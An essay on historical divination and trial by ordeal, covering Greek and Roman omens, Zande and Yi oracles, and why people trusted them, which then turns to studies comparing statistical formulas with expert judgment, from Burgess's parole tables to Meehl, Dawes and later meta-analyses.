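A Greek general sacrificed animals before he marched and again before he fought. He chose the question, which was generally whether to go ahead with a particular move. A seer then examined the liver for missing or misshapen parts. The general could look too, and an experienced one could interpret what he saw. If the signs were bad, he could sacrifice again, commonly up to three times in a day, and start again the next morning. Beerden (2013), in *Worlds full of signs*, finds Greek divination strikingly flexible compared with Roman and Mesopotamian practice, and suggests that weak institutions may be the reason.

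The soldier and writer Xenophon describes a dispute over sacrifices in 400 BC, when he was one of the generals of a Greek mercenary army stranded on the Black Sea coast. Food was running out, but the sacrifices made to learn whether the army should leave camp kept giving bad signs. Some of the men said that Xenophon had persuaded the seer to report this because he wanted to found a city there. He invited anyone who liked, and especially any other seer in the army, to watch the next sacrifice. The signs were bad again, and they stayed bad in the sacrifices that followed. Another general, Neon, gave up waiting and led about two thousand men out to forage. Enemy cavalry killed some five hundred of them. Soon afterwards a ship arrived with food, the first animal sacrificed that morning gave good signs, and the army moved. Xenophon is the only witness to much of this, and his account makes him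 look very good.

Being allowed to ask again can greatly affect the answer. If each sacrificed animal has an even chance of looking favourable, a general who stops at the first good sign will get one within three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). In the Zande procedure, a second test could cancel the first, whatever its result. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) gives other examples of repetition used as a check, such as the Tiv of Nigeria, who wanted at least four signs to agree. The paper treats repetition as evidence that people wanted accurate information and not just reassurance. This is convincing for the Tiv but less so for the Yi of south-west China, another of its examples. A Yi client who is unsure which animal to sacrifice has a second diviner burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read the cracks. If the signs are bad, the client repeats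 the whole procedure until a good one appears.

A commander could also fake the sign. In a story from a Roman collection of stratagems, Alexander the Great had letters promising him victory written on the hand that was to hold the animal's entrails, so that the letters would transfer to the flesh for the soldiers to see. Hong and Henrich note that such tricks worked only because most of the soldiers believed in the method.

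Roman generals carried sacred chickens, whose greedy eating was a good sign. A keeper watched them and reported to the general. In 293 BC, according to the historian Livy, a keeper told the consul Papirius that the chickens were eating when they were not. Papirius learned the truth before the battle and fought anyway. He reasoned that he had received a favourable report, and that anyone who made a false one brought the god's anger on himself. He then put the chicken-keepers in the front line, where a stray javelin killed the guilty man. Many historians have seen Roman public divination as above all a tool of the political elite, and this story fits that view. Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow accept that divination had such uses, but object that historians who take this approach are telling the people concerned what they were "really" doing. Papirius, at least in Livy's telling, was pleased to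 have found a loophole and apparently never considered ignoring the omen.

### Who took the blame

Papirius had settled in advance who would answer for a disaster. Usually people settled it afterwards, and they did not always blame the diviner.

Hong and Henrich report, from other researchers' fieldwork, that among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, the leaders of a failed raid take the blame if they disregarded a divination. A leader therefore has good reason to obey, because a failure is easier to excuse if he followed the diviner's advice than if he followed his own judgment. The Roman admiral Claudius Pulcher became the standard warning against ignoring divination. In 249 BC his chickens refused to eat, a bad omen, so he had them thrown overboard, saying they could drink instead. He then lost most of his fleet, and a court in Rome fined him heavily. Polybius, the earliest historian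 of the battle, mentions the trial but not the chickens, so people may have embellished the story to explain the defeat.

In 413 BC the Athenians lost an entire expedition in Sicily. Thucydides says they were furious with the politicians who had urged it and with the seers and oracle-readers who had encouraged them to hope for victory, as though they had not voted for the expedition themselves.

Sometimes the person who asked was held responsible for the outcome. Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia, learned from Delphi that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, the Pythia replied that he should have sent again to ask which empire was meant. The kingdom of Bamoun in Cameroon had a harsher rule, which Zeitlyn found among the laws that King Njoya repealed. Anyone who consulted a diviner about a sick notable and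 announced that the notable would live was executed if the notable then died. Another Bamoun law made it a capital offence to consult the divining spider at all, since the answer might reveal the state of the king's health.

When a session with the poison oracle went badly, the Azande mostly blamed the conditions of the test. They said that somebody had broken a food taboo or that a witch had interfered with the poison, and these explanations helped protect belief in the oracle. So there was nobody to punish, though people might throw away a batch of poison.

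### Trial by ordeal

The Azande occasionally gave the poison to a person instead of a chicken. A man condemned by the test on chickens could offer to drink the poison himself, and princes sometimes had it given to slave boys in important cases. In medieval Europe, ordeals normally tested people.

Courts used ordeals mainly when they had no good witnesses and did not trust the accused person's oath. In the ordeal of hot iron, the accused fasted and heard mass, a priest blessed the iron, and the accused carried it about nine feet. The priest bandaged the hand and inspected it three days later. A clean wound meant innocence and a festering one meant guilt. In the ordeal of hot water, the accused plucked a stone from a cauldron. In the ordeal of cold water, those who sank were innocent and those who floated were guilty. The court framed the question and a priest generally read the answer, so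 he must have had some discretion when a burn was half healed.

Leeson argues that ordeals sorted the guilty from the innocent quite well. People believed God would protect the innocent and let the guilty burn, so only innocent defendants were willing to undergo an ordeal. Officials knew this and could make sure the "boiling" water was not really boiling.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the accused faces a penalty of 50 if he confesses or settles and 100 if he fails the ordeal. He will choose the ordeal if he thinks his chance of failing is below one half. An innocent man who trusts God puts it at 10 per cent, which makes his expected penalty 10, so he accepts the ordeal. A guilty man who puts it at 90 per cent has an expected penalty of 90, so he confesses. Neither has to be certain, but their estimates have to fall on opposite sides of one half. The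 priest can't acquit every volunteer, though, because guilty people would soon notice and volunteer as well.

The best figures come from Várad in Hungary (now Oradea in Romania), where the clergy kept a register of ordeals between 1208 and 1235. Of the 208 completed hot-iron ordeals it records, the accused passed 130, or 62.5 per cent. Red-hot iron ought to injure nearly everyone who carries it, so a pass rate this high suggests that somebody was cooling the iron or judging the wounds leniently. The register also includes cases in which the parties settled or withdrew before the ordeal, as expected if the argument is correct.

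But nobody knows which of the 208 were guilty, so the figures can't show that the ordeal sorted them correctly. Priests who were merciful, or who favoured people with a good name, would have produced a similar pass rate. If only the innocent came forward, the 78 who failed were innocent too, unless some were guilty people who doubted that God would intervene. The theory also requires the accused to have a choice, but in England from 1166, men whom a local jury accused of serious crimes had to undergo the ordeal of cold water. Those who passed but had a bad enough reputation still had to leave the kingdom, so the authorities did not treat a pass as proof of innocence.

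Some contemporaries suspected the priests or the method. In the 1090s, according to the chronicler Eadmer, fifty men accused of taking King William II's deer all came through the hot iron unharmed. The king refused to believe the result and swore that he would judge such cases himself from then on. A century later, the Paris theologian Peter the Chanter told of a pilgrim who came home without his companion and was accused of murder by his neighbours. They hanged him after he failed the ordeal, but the companion later came home.

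### What replaced the ordeal

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of the Western Church under Pope Innocent III, forbade priests to bless the water or the iron. Theologians had objected for decades that an ordeal tested God by demanding a miracle, and that the clergy should have no part in shedding blood. The ban did not outlaw ordeals for laymen, but without a priest to invoke God, carrying a hot iron proved nothing, and kings and courts gradually abandoned them. The Várad register has entries for another twenty years after the council.

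England had no replacement ready for the ordeal. In 1219 the royal council told the travelling judges to imprison people strongly suspected of the worst crimes, banish those suspected of less serious ones, take sureties from the rest, and otherwise use their own discretion. The judges soon began putting the question of guilt to juries of local men, who had long been responsible for naming suspects. A jury's verdict, like the result of an ordeal, came without reasons, but the jurors were neighbours who might know something about the case. Because this form of judgment was new and merely human, the courts thought they needed the accused person's consent. A statute of 1275 sent those who refused to a harsh prison until they agreed, and this later became the practice of piling weights on them. Some chose to die that way because a man who had not been convicted could still leave his goods to his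 family. Parliament didn't end the practice until 1772.

On much of the Continent a professional judge took over. Under this inquisitorial procedure, he questioned witnesses and collected evidence himself, following rules drawn from Roman and Church law. To convict someone of a capital crime he needed two eyewitnesses or a confession, and circumstantial evidence was not enough, however strong. These rules protected people from a judge's whims, but few murders had two eyewitnesses, so courts allowed the judge to torture a suspect when he had part of the proof, such as one eyewitness. Italian cities were making laws about this by the mid-thirteenth century. The suspect had to repeat the confession afterwards without torture, but if he withdrew it, the judge could torture him again.

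*Truth-making institutions* (Mercier and Boyer, 2021) groups juries and judicial torture with ordeals and divination as ways of establishing an official version of what happened. Europe still needed an official version after it abandoned ordeals, but it changed who supplied it. Societies rarely take decisions back from a device in this way, and much of the pressure to do so came from within the institution that ran the ordeals.

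The Azande, by contrast, lost their oracle largely through outside pressure. British colonial courts refused to accept its verdicts as evidence, so husbands could not prove adultery and accused men could not clear themselves. Evans-Pritchard found that Zande princes applied the imported rules without believing in them. The colonial government also made it hard to cross into the Belgian Congo, where the poison creeper grew. Benge has since disappeared, and the Azande have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle that also uses chickens. Markó's *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* describes how the operator cuts the bird's throat and reads the answer from where it dies and how it lies.

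## Why did people go on trusting oracles that could not predict?

When the Azande lost the poison for their oracle, they turned to another people's chicken oracle, although neither could reveal who had bewitched whom. Such persistence can be harmful. Some villagers in south-west China consult a diviner about an illness before they see a doctor, and Hong and Henrich report that they often reach the doctor late, for example when appendicitis has already become acute. Some scholars think people simply overrated their oracles, while others think the oracles helped people in ways unrelated to prediction.

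### Hunting by a burnt bone

In 1957 the American sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed such a benefit for the Naskapi custom of choosing where to hunt by reading the cracks in a burnt shoulder blade. He argued that the cracks were useful because they had nothing to do with where the caribou were. Machinamenta's *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's retelling of this argument in *The Secret of Our Success*. The hunters read the marks as a map and held the bone in an orientation fixed in advance, which would have stopped anyone from turning it towards a place he already favoured.

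Suppose there are two hunting grounds, and the game learns to avoid the one hunters visit more. Hunters who go north 70 per cent of the time will find animals only in the south, so they succeed 30 per cent of the time. Hunters who let the bone choose, and so visit each ground half the time, give the animals no pattern to learn and succeed 50 per cent of the time. In general, hunters who go north with probability p succeed with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is highest when p is one half. Even if the bone were slightly biased and sent them north 55 per cent of the time, they would still succeed 45 per cent of the time.

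This depends on the caribou reacting to the hunters. If caribou spend 70 per cent of their time in the north because the grazing is better, whatever the hunters do, hunters who always go north succeed 70 per cent of the time. They would lose more than a quarter of their meat by following the bone instead.

At least one group of Naskapi, now known as Innu, seems to have been closer to this second case. Tanner (2021), in *An Embarrassment of Riches*, reports that they took most of their caribou in late summer, where the migrating herd crossed the George River. In 1906 an explorer came across eight men and boys, camping there with their families, who had speared at least 1,200 animals in a few weeks. They needed to know where the crossing was, and being unpredictable would have gained them nothing. Randomizing might have helped more at other times of year, when the herd scattered, or further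 south, where small herds were always on the move. But in winter hunters could also follow fresh tracks in the snow.

Vollweiler and Sanchez replied to Moore in 1983 that the hunters did not randomize. The objection is serious because the benefit disappears if people use the bone selectively. A hunter who reads the cracks with last week's tracks in mind, or ignores a reading he thinks foolish, is following his own habits again.

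According to Tanner, the hunters regarded a kill as a gift from the animal, and saw divination, like dreams and drumming, as a way of communicating with the animals and the spirits that controlled them, not as a random choice. The custom could still have survived because it improved hunting, even if no one understood why, but nobody seems to have compared hunts with and without the bone. Even if Moore was right about the Naskapi, his argument doesn't extend to most other oracles, because it depends on animals learning to avoid hunters. The Yi and Wa of south-west China, for example, mainly ask diviners about the cause of an illness or misfortune.

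### Selective reports of success

In his later work with Hong, Henrich argues instead that people consult diviners to find things out, and overestimate how often divination works. Of the 76 Yi and Wa villagers they interviewed, 96 per cent said that some diviners were better than others. Villagers often compared seeing several diviners to getting a second medical opinion. Hong adds that Mambila diviners, who read answers from the movements of a spider, first ask it something obvious, such as "Am I here?", and discard the spider if it gets this wrong.

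Hong and Henrich also asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works. The average answer was 64 per cent, the most common was about three quarters, and 9 per cent said it never works. The question covered magic as well as divination, so the average does not measure trust in oracles alone. The Chinese word used in the question, *mixin*, also means superstition, and the interviewer was an outsider from the United States. Both may have made people sound more sceptical than they were.

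The figure of 64 per cent is also hard to dispute. Many illnesses pass by themselves, so a useless sacrifice will often seem to have cured the patient. If 64 per cent of patients recover after a sacrifice, a villager who gives that figure has counted correctly and is wrong only about the cause. Hong found that many Nuosu (a branch of the Yi) with little schooling think a diviner who predicts a baby's sex correctly half the time has mediocre to good ability, and do not compare that record with guessing.

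Hong and Henrich built a simulation to show how people could come to overrate a method. Each simulated person keeps two totals, α for evidence that the method works and β for evidence that it doesn't. The person's mean estimate of how often the method works is α/(α + β). Both totals start above zero, reflecting intuition or upbringing. People then add evidence from their own consultations, other people's stories and watching what others do. The next generation starts with the same initial totals and learns from the previous one.

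Stories about an oracle can mislead even if nobody lies. An oracle that answers yes or no and is right half the time would give 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones in 200 consultations. If people tell stories about 60 of the right answers but only 20 of the wrong ones, a listener hears of 80 cases, and the oracle appears to have been right in 75 per cent of them.

Now suppose a young woman starts with totals of 1 and 1. She consults the oracle four times, gets two right answers, and hears 20 stories, of which 15 are about successes. Her totals become

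α = 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 and β = 1 + 2 + 5 = 8

so she thinks the oracle is right 18/26, or about 69 per cent, of the time. Her own experience gave her the correct figure, but she had too little of it to outweigh the stories.

The bias in written records can be larger than this. Hong and a colleague collected predictions of babies' sex from Chinese texts ranging from ancient oracle bones to local histories, and found that around 90 per cent were reported as correct. If the methods did no better than chance, failures were about as common as successes, yet writers recorded only about one failure for every nine successes. Some writers may also have invented predictions after the birth.

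Watching other people can mislead too. If recovery is worth ten chickens to a patient and the ritual costs one, the ritual is worth trying if its chance of success is above one in ten. A neighbour who thinks the chance is 15 per cent and one who thinks it is 90 per cent will both go to the diviner, and a child who sees them go can't tell which of them is the sceptic. This effect was small in the simulations. When the method really worked 10 per cent of the time, raising the benefit from five times the cost to ten times increased the average belief in its success rate from about 9 per cent to about 15. Starting beliefs mattered more. In another set of runs, the most favourable starting beliefs raised the average to 34 per cent.

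Believers could also explain failures away, as the Azande did, and Hong doesn't think this was necessarily irrational. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's physics and proposed an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. Hong draws on work by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, which implies that people can reasonably attribute a failure mostly to something other than their main theory, but should still lose some confidence in the theory.

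An example with invented numbers shows how long excuses can protect an oracle. A woman is 95 per cent sure that reading bones works when done competently, and she thinks four diviners in five are competent. She assumes that a competent diviner using a sound method is always right, and that any other answer is no better than a coin toss. One wrong answer should cut her confidence in that diviner from 80 per cent to 17, but her confidence in the method only from 95 to 79. If a second diviner is also wrong, her confidence in the method should fall to 43. So excuses alone would not save the method for long if she heard about every failure. But if she hears of three right answers and one wrong one, each from a different diviner, her confidence in the method should rise from 95 per cent to 96.

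Vague answers also help a diviner because they are hard to prove wrong, but clients don't always accept them. Nuosu villagers complained to Hong about diviners who told people that they owned red clothes or had headaches. In another researcher's study, a Chinese client was impressed by a diviner who told him he had broken his elbow at the age of five, which he had forgotten but his mother later confirmed. To earn that kind of reputation, a diviner has to risk mistakes. Hong treats the right balance between precision and safety as an open question, though a diviner can make bold guesses more often if people soon forget the wrong ones.

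### Answers without an author

Selective reporting could make almost any method look good, so it doesn't explain why diviners in unrelated societies so often shake, burn or drop something to get an answer. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, in *Why divination?* (2020), points to a common feature he calls "ostensive detachment", a display that the diviner is not the author of the answer. People normally judge a statement partly by what the speaker might gain from it, using mental processes that Mercier and Boyer call epistemic vigilance. A man whose cousin accuses a neighbour of witchcraft may wonder what the cousin has against her. He has less reason to suspect a grudge when the accusation comes from a pattern of cracks.

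Hong describes how the Shona of Zimbabwe used diviners when a death or illness raised suspicions of witchcraft. The head of a family group could collect a token, such as a string of beads or a piece of cloth, from every woman in his village and send them all to a diviner. The diviner returned only the token of the woman he judged guilty. The women then gathered to identify it, and its owner could demand a second diviner. If nobody had told the diviner which token was whose, he could not have favoured or framed anyone.

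In much of eastern and southern Africa, people deliberately go to diviners who don't know them, and they may refuse to help the diviner. One diviner told a sick Gisu schoolboy in Uganda that the cause might be ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft, and listed some common women's names. The boy denied everything. He later admitted that he had suspected witchcraft himself and that one of the names was possible, but he had wanted the diviner to tell him, and the diviner was too obviously guessing.

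Boyer's idea explains why people might prefer an oracle to a neighbour's opinion, but not why they think the oracle knows anything. Nobody decides the result of a coin toss either, but few people would use one to identify a murderer. People who trust an oracle must also believe that a god or spirit directs the result, or that everything in the universe is connected, so that the cracks in a bone can reflect events elsewhere. Hong therefore treats detachment as one of several features that make an oracle more credible, along with the age of the method and the experience of the diviner. He thinks such features make sense only within a particular culture.

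The villagers' belief that some diviners are better than others is consistent with Boyer's account. The display only has to persuade people that the sign is independent of the diviner. Diviners can still differ in how well they read the sign, just as some radiologists read X-rays better than others even though none of them creates the shadows.

Hong and Henrich doubt that inborn intuitions are needed to explain belief in divination. In their simulations, people who start out sceptical can still come to overrate a method if they give enough weight to what others do. They also cite Margaret Mead, who reported in 1932 that among the Manus of Papua New Guinea, adults were more prone to magical thinking than children. Her finding counts against the idea that people are born inclined to think magically, but it is weaker evidence against Boyer's argument, which is about how people judge a speaker's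 motives.

### Settling disputes, calming people and sharing blame

An answer with no apparent author can also be useful to a group. Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu of central Africa, thought their diviners picked up the tensions in a group from their clients' responses and worked towards a verdict that most of them would accept. George Park argued in 1963 that consulting a diviner about where to build a house made the decision less personal, which mattered when a man was in effect deciding whether to leave his relatives. Boyer's essay *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* compares diviners to politicians who say they are following the science, and argues that saying so lets leaders avoid conflict and pass on responsibility for their decisions.

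Another common theory is that divination calms people. Bronislaw Malinowski, one of the first anthropologists to do long fieldwork, thought people turned to magic when their practical knowledge was not enough, and that magic kept them confident. Some consultations may have calmed people, but others, such as Bamina's with the Zande poison oracle, must have been frightening. A Shona woman whose token came back could lose her marriage and her home.

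Hong's main objection to these functional theories is that most of the effects they describe depend on people already believing the answers, as Alexander's trick with the entrails did. He gives an example from China in 7 BC, when someone fabricated a report that Mars had come close to the star Antares, a terrible sign for a ruler. The emperor made his chancellor take responsibility by killing himself. Modern calculations show that Mars could not have been near Antares that year. The report helped shift blame only because people thought a real sighting would have mattered.

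The objection is weaker for disputes. Two brothers who have agreed to toss a coin for a field can accept the result without believing that it shows who deserves the field. But a family that wants to know who killed a child is asking for a fact, and an arbitrary answer would satisfy them only if they believed it was true.

Many anthropologists reject Hong's whole approach. Martin Holbraad, who has studied divination in Cuba, argues that divination would be "an astonishingly bad" technique for getting information about the world, so diviners must be offering something else. He thinks a verdict changes the client's world instead of describing it, by giving her a new way to understand her experiences. It therefore can't be false in the way a weather forecast can.

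Hong replies that a bad technique can last a long time. Doctors trying to cure their patients bled them for centuries, usually without benefit and often with harm. He also suspects that anthropologists avoid the obvious reading because they do not want to call the people they study irrational. Some may, but that does not show that Holbraad is wrong. The behaviour of clients is better evidence against him. If a verdict could not be false, nobody would need to test the spider first or travel to another village for a second opinion.

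Still, people may consult a diviner without being sure what they think. NOMIS Foundation's *A motley of attitudes* (2026) summarises a paper by Ryan McKay and colleagues, who argue that people approach magic with a changing mixture of conviction, doubt and imagination. Someone who says that a ritual works may be expressing hope or a willingness to act, and may even mistake this for firm belief. Much of the 64 per cent in the Yi survey could therefore reflect hope. Hong and Henrich's model partly allows for this, because a doubtful patient may still pay for a ritual that is cheap compared with a cure.

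### How people came to doubt

Hong and Henrich link the decline of divination to the spread of science in two ways. People who grow up with a scientific view of cause and effect find most oracles implausible before they see any evidence, and scientists count the failures that people ordinarily leave out of their stories.

In China and Japan, governments and reformers did much to spread these new standards after contact with Western military technology. Japan banned some traditional practices by law in the late nineteenth century. The reformer Chen Duxiu told Chinese readers in 1915 that divination was nonsense because it contradicted science, and the Republic of China later turned temples into schools. Much of this pressure came from new authorities who said the methods could not work, rather than from clients who had counted their diviners' mistakes. It also stopped some people from consulting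 diviners openly, though they may still have believed in divination.

In the Yi survey, people with more schooling gave much the same estimates as people with less. This is some evidence against the idea that schooling weakens belief, although a sample of 47 could easily miss a moderate difference. Many of the villagers now prefer modern medicine anyway, because they can see that it works and a doctor can show them what is wrong on a scan.

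## Do formulas judge better than experts?

In the 1920s, American parole boards relied mostly on common sense to decide which prisoners to release. A Minnesota rule required board members to consider a man's conduct in prison, his history, his character and the nature of his crime, among other things. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, complained that the rule did not specify how much weight to give each factor. In Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess had counted parole failures, a check that few clients of diviners made on the advice they received.

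### Burgess's parole table

Burgess's study, which came out in 1928, used the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions, 1,000 from each. He classified every man on 21 factors, such as offence, criminal record, age and work history, and worked out what share of each class had violated parole. A man then scored one point for each factor on which his class had a lower violation rate than the average for his institution. At Joliet prison, where the average was 28.4 per cent, the scores came out like this (the numbers of violators are worked out from the rates):

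| Points | Men | Violators | Violation rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0 |

A hypothetical prisoner at Joliet with an irregular work record would get a point for it, because men with such records violated parole 24.3 per cent of the time, which is below the average. If he also got a point on ten of the other twenty factors, his total would be 11 and his expected violation rate would be 22.7 per cent. But if a clerk had classed his jobs as casual work, which had a violation rate of 30.3 per cent, he would have 10 points and an expected rate of 34.1 per cent. Some of Burgess's categories left the clerk a lot of choice. Under "social type" a man could be a hobo, a ne'er-do-well,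 a drunkard or a gangster, and Vold noted that the same man could easily be all of them at once.

The rates at the two ends of the table are far apart, but few men were at either end. If the board had predicted success for all 1,000 men, it would have been wrong about the 285 or so who violated parole. If it had predicted failure for the men with six points or fewer and success for the rest, it would still have made about 243 errors, only 15 per cent fewer. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports that 22 published tables reduced errors by an average of 16 per cent.

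The table works better for choosing between men. The 515 men with at least 11 points had a violation rate of about 10 per cent, against 48 per cent for the others, so a board that could release only half of them could have avoided most of the failures. These figures somewhat overstate the table's accuracy, because Burgess tested the points on the same men whose records he had used to assign them. The board had also paroled all these men, so the table could not show how the men it refused would have behaved.

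Three prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas Burgess's method gave an answer for every man. In 1934 a researcher asked several inmates for their hunches about 150 men they knew. By 1950 the outcome was known for 110 of them. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, though neither did much better than assuming the average rate for everyone.

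Illinois began using parole prediction tables in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, explains that an actuary gave the parole board each man's expected violation rate, but the members still had to use their own judgment. They also had a psychiatrist's report, knew of any job waiting for the man, and heard from the prisoner himself. Burgess thought the rate would not serve its purpose if the board applied it too mechanically.

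The tables also went out of date. Violation rates fell during the 1930s, and a table made in 1938 from older cases overestimated the rate among men paroled in 1939 and 1940 by about 13 per cent on average. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin later found a way to correct the table each year using the records of men who had just finished their first year on parole. He also found that 12 factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21.

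### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a general argument out of comparisons like these in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He separated the kind of information someone has from the way they combine it. A formula can include an interviewer's impression, and a psychologist can weigh a test score in her head. Meehl asked whether mechanical prediction or holistic judgment makes better use of the same facts. Many of his colleagues answered that they used both. But the two methods often disagree, and if a dental school's formula favours an applicant whom the committee wants to reject, the school has to choose which to follow.

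A 1941 study by Wittman clearly shows the difference between having information and combining it. Wittman made a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Several of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. According to figures Grove and Meehl took from Wittman's graph, the scale was right about roughly 81 per cent of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists about 45 per cent. The comparison probably favoured the psychiatrists, because the staff's earlier predictions may have influenced how they later rated the results.

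Meehl found about twenty comparisons of formulas with experts. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts, and a critic soon showed that the exception rested on faulty statistics. Experts did not beat formulas even when they had more information. In a study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student and reading a long questionnaire and several more test results. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

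Even so, Meehl thought that a person should sometimes override the formula. A formula might give a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no item for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one, but anybody can see that he will stay at home.

Experts override formulas too often. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and is right about 80 of them. An official overrides it 22 times. In two of those cases she has noticed a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account, so she corrects two errors. In the other 20 she only has a feeling that the person is different. If that feeling has no predictive value, the formula was right in 16 of those cases and wrong in 4. She has therefore corrected 6 errors and made 16 new ones, leaving 70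 correct predictions instead of 80. Her overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half the cases she picks, and such cases are hard to pick out when the formula is usually right.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Some of these exceptions may have been good choices, but on the whole they made hiring worse.

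People find this hard to learn from experience. An admissions officer sees the students he admitted do well, partly because the course is good, and never sees what the rejected applicants would have done. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, gives the example of a waiter who decides that some customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he expected. A formula's mistakes, by contrast, are easy to notice. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that gave up a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had ever beaten it.

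### Equal weights

A formula needs weights, which are usually found by fitting them to past cases with statistical regression. Dawes found that this step often adds surprisingly little. He wanted to predict how teachers would rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon some years after admission, using each applicant's test score, college grades and how selective their college was.

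Test scores, grades and selectivity come in different units, so each has to be converted to a common scale first. An applicant's standardized score on each measure is the number of standard deviations he is above or below the average. Suppose the average test score is 650 with a standard deviation of 50, the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average selectivity is 3 with a standard deviation of 1.

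| | Test | Grades | Selectivity | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 → +2 | 3.3 → −1 | 3 → 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Applicant B | 680 → +0.6 | 3.7 → +1 | 4 → +1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

B comes out ahead either way, although the weights in the last column make the test count two and a half times as much as the college. Some weights would put A ahead, but moderate changes in the weights change little of the ranking. If two standardized facts X and Y are unrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8 (1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none). When the facts tend to go together, as test scores and grades usually do, the correlation is even higher.

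For the real students, equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' later ratings. Fitted weights gave 0.38 when Dawes tried them on students he had not used to fit them. The admissions committee's own ratings gave 0.19, though he could make this comparison for only 23 of the 111 students. Fitted weights did worse than equal weights because they also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula to beat equal weights.

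Fitting the weights helps when there is enough data. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, with eleven test scores for each, fitted weights reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Grove and Meehl also found that weighted formulas generally did better than simple sums. Vold's parole data were closer to the Oregon result, with weighted and unweighted scores putting his 1,192 Minnesota cases in nearly the same order.

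Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan even tried choosing the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. On average, these random formulas beat the human judges in all four studies of patients and students they examined, though only barely for the psychiatric patients. The result reflects the experts' inconsistency as much as the formulas' quality, because a tired judge may rate the same file differently on two afternoons, while even a badly weighted formula always gives it the same score.

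Somebody still has to decide which facts to put in the formula and which way each should count, and Dawes thought experts were good at this. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a number of features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

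### What the meta-analyses found

Later researchers pooled the comparisons. The largest review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In an earlier version of the count, Grove and Meehl reported that the formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least about as large as the difference between being right 60 per cent of the time and 50 per cent.

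A tie usually favors the formula, because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But building a formula also costs money, and somebody has to keep it up to date, as the Illinois tables showed.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most carefully selected studies, formulas were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. The gap was wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) found that formulas had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when people combined the same kinds of information in their heads. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the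 variation in performance unexplained. A dean who heard that Dawes's formula had a correlation of 0.4 and his committee 0.2 replied that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16 per cent of the variation was better than explaining 4, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84 per cent could be predicted.

Critics object that many of the comparisons were weak. Some of the "experts" were students, and others had to predict things they normally wouldn't, such as a number on a scale. Grove and Meehl reply that training and experience made little difference to the results, and that the experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Practising bankers did no better in a study by Robert Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. On average, they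 judged 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Dawes pointed out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80 per cent correctly, and that only nine of the officers beat it. However, he seems to have chosen the ratio after seeing the results, which makes the comparison less fair than it sounds.

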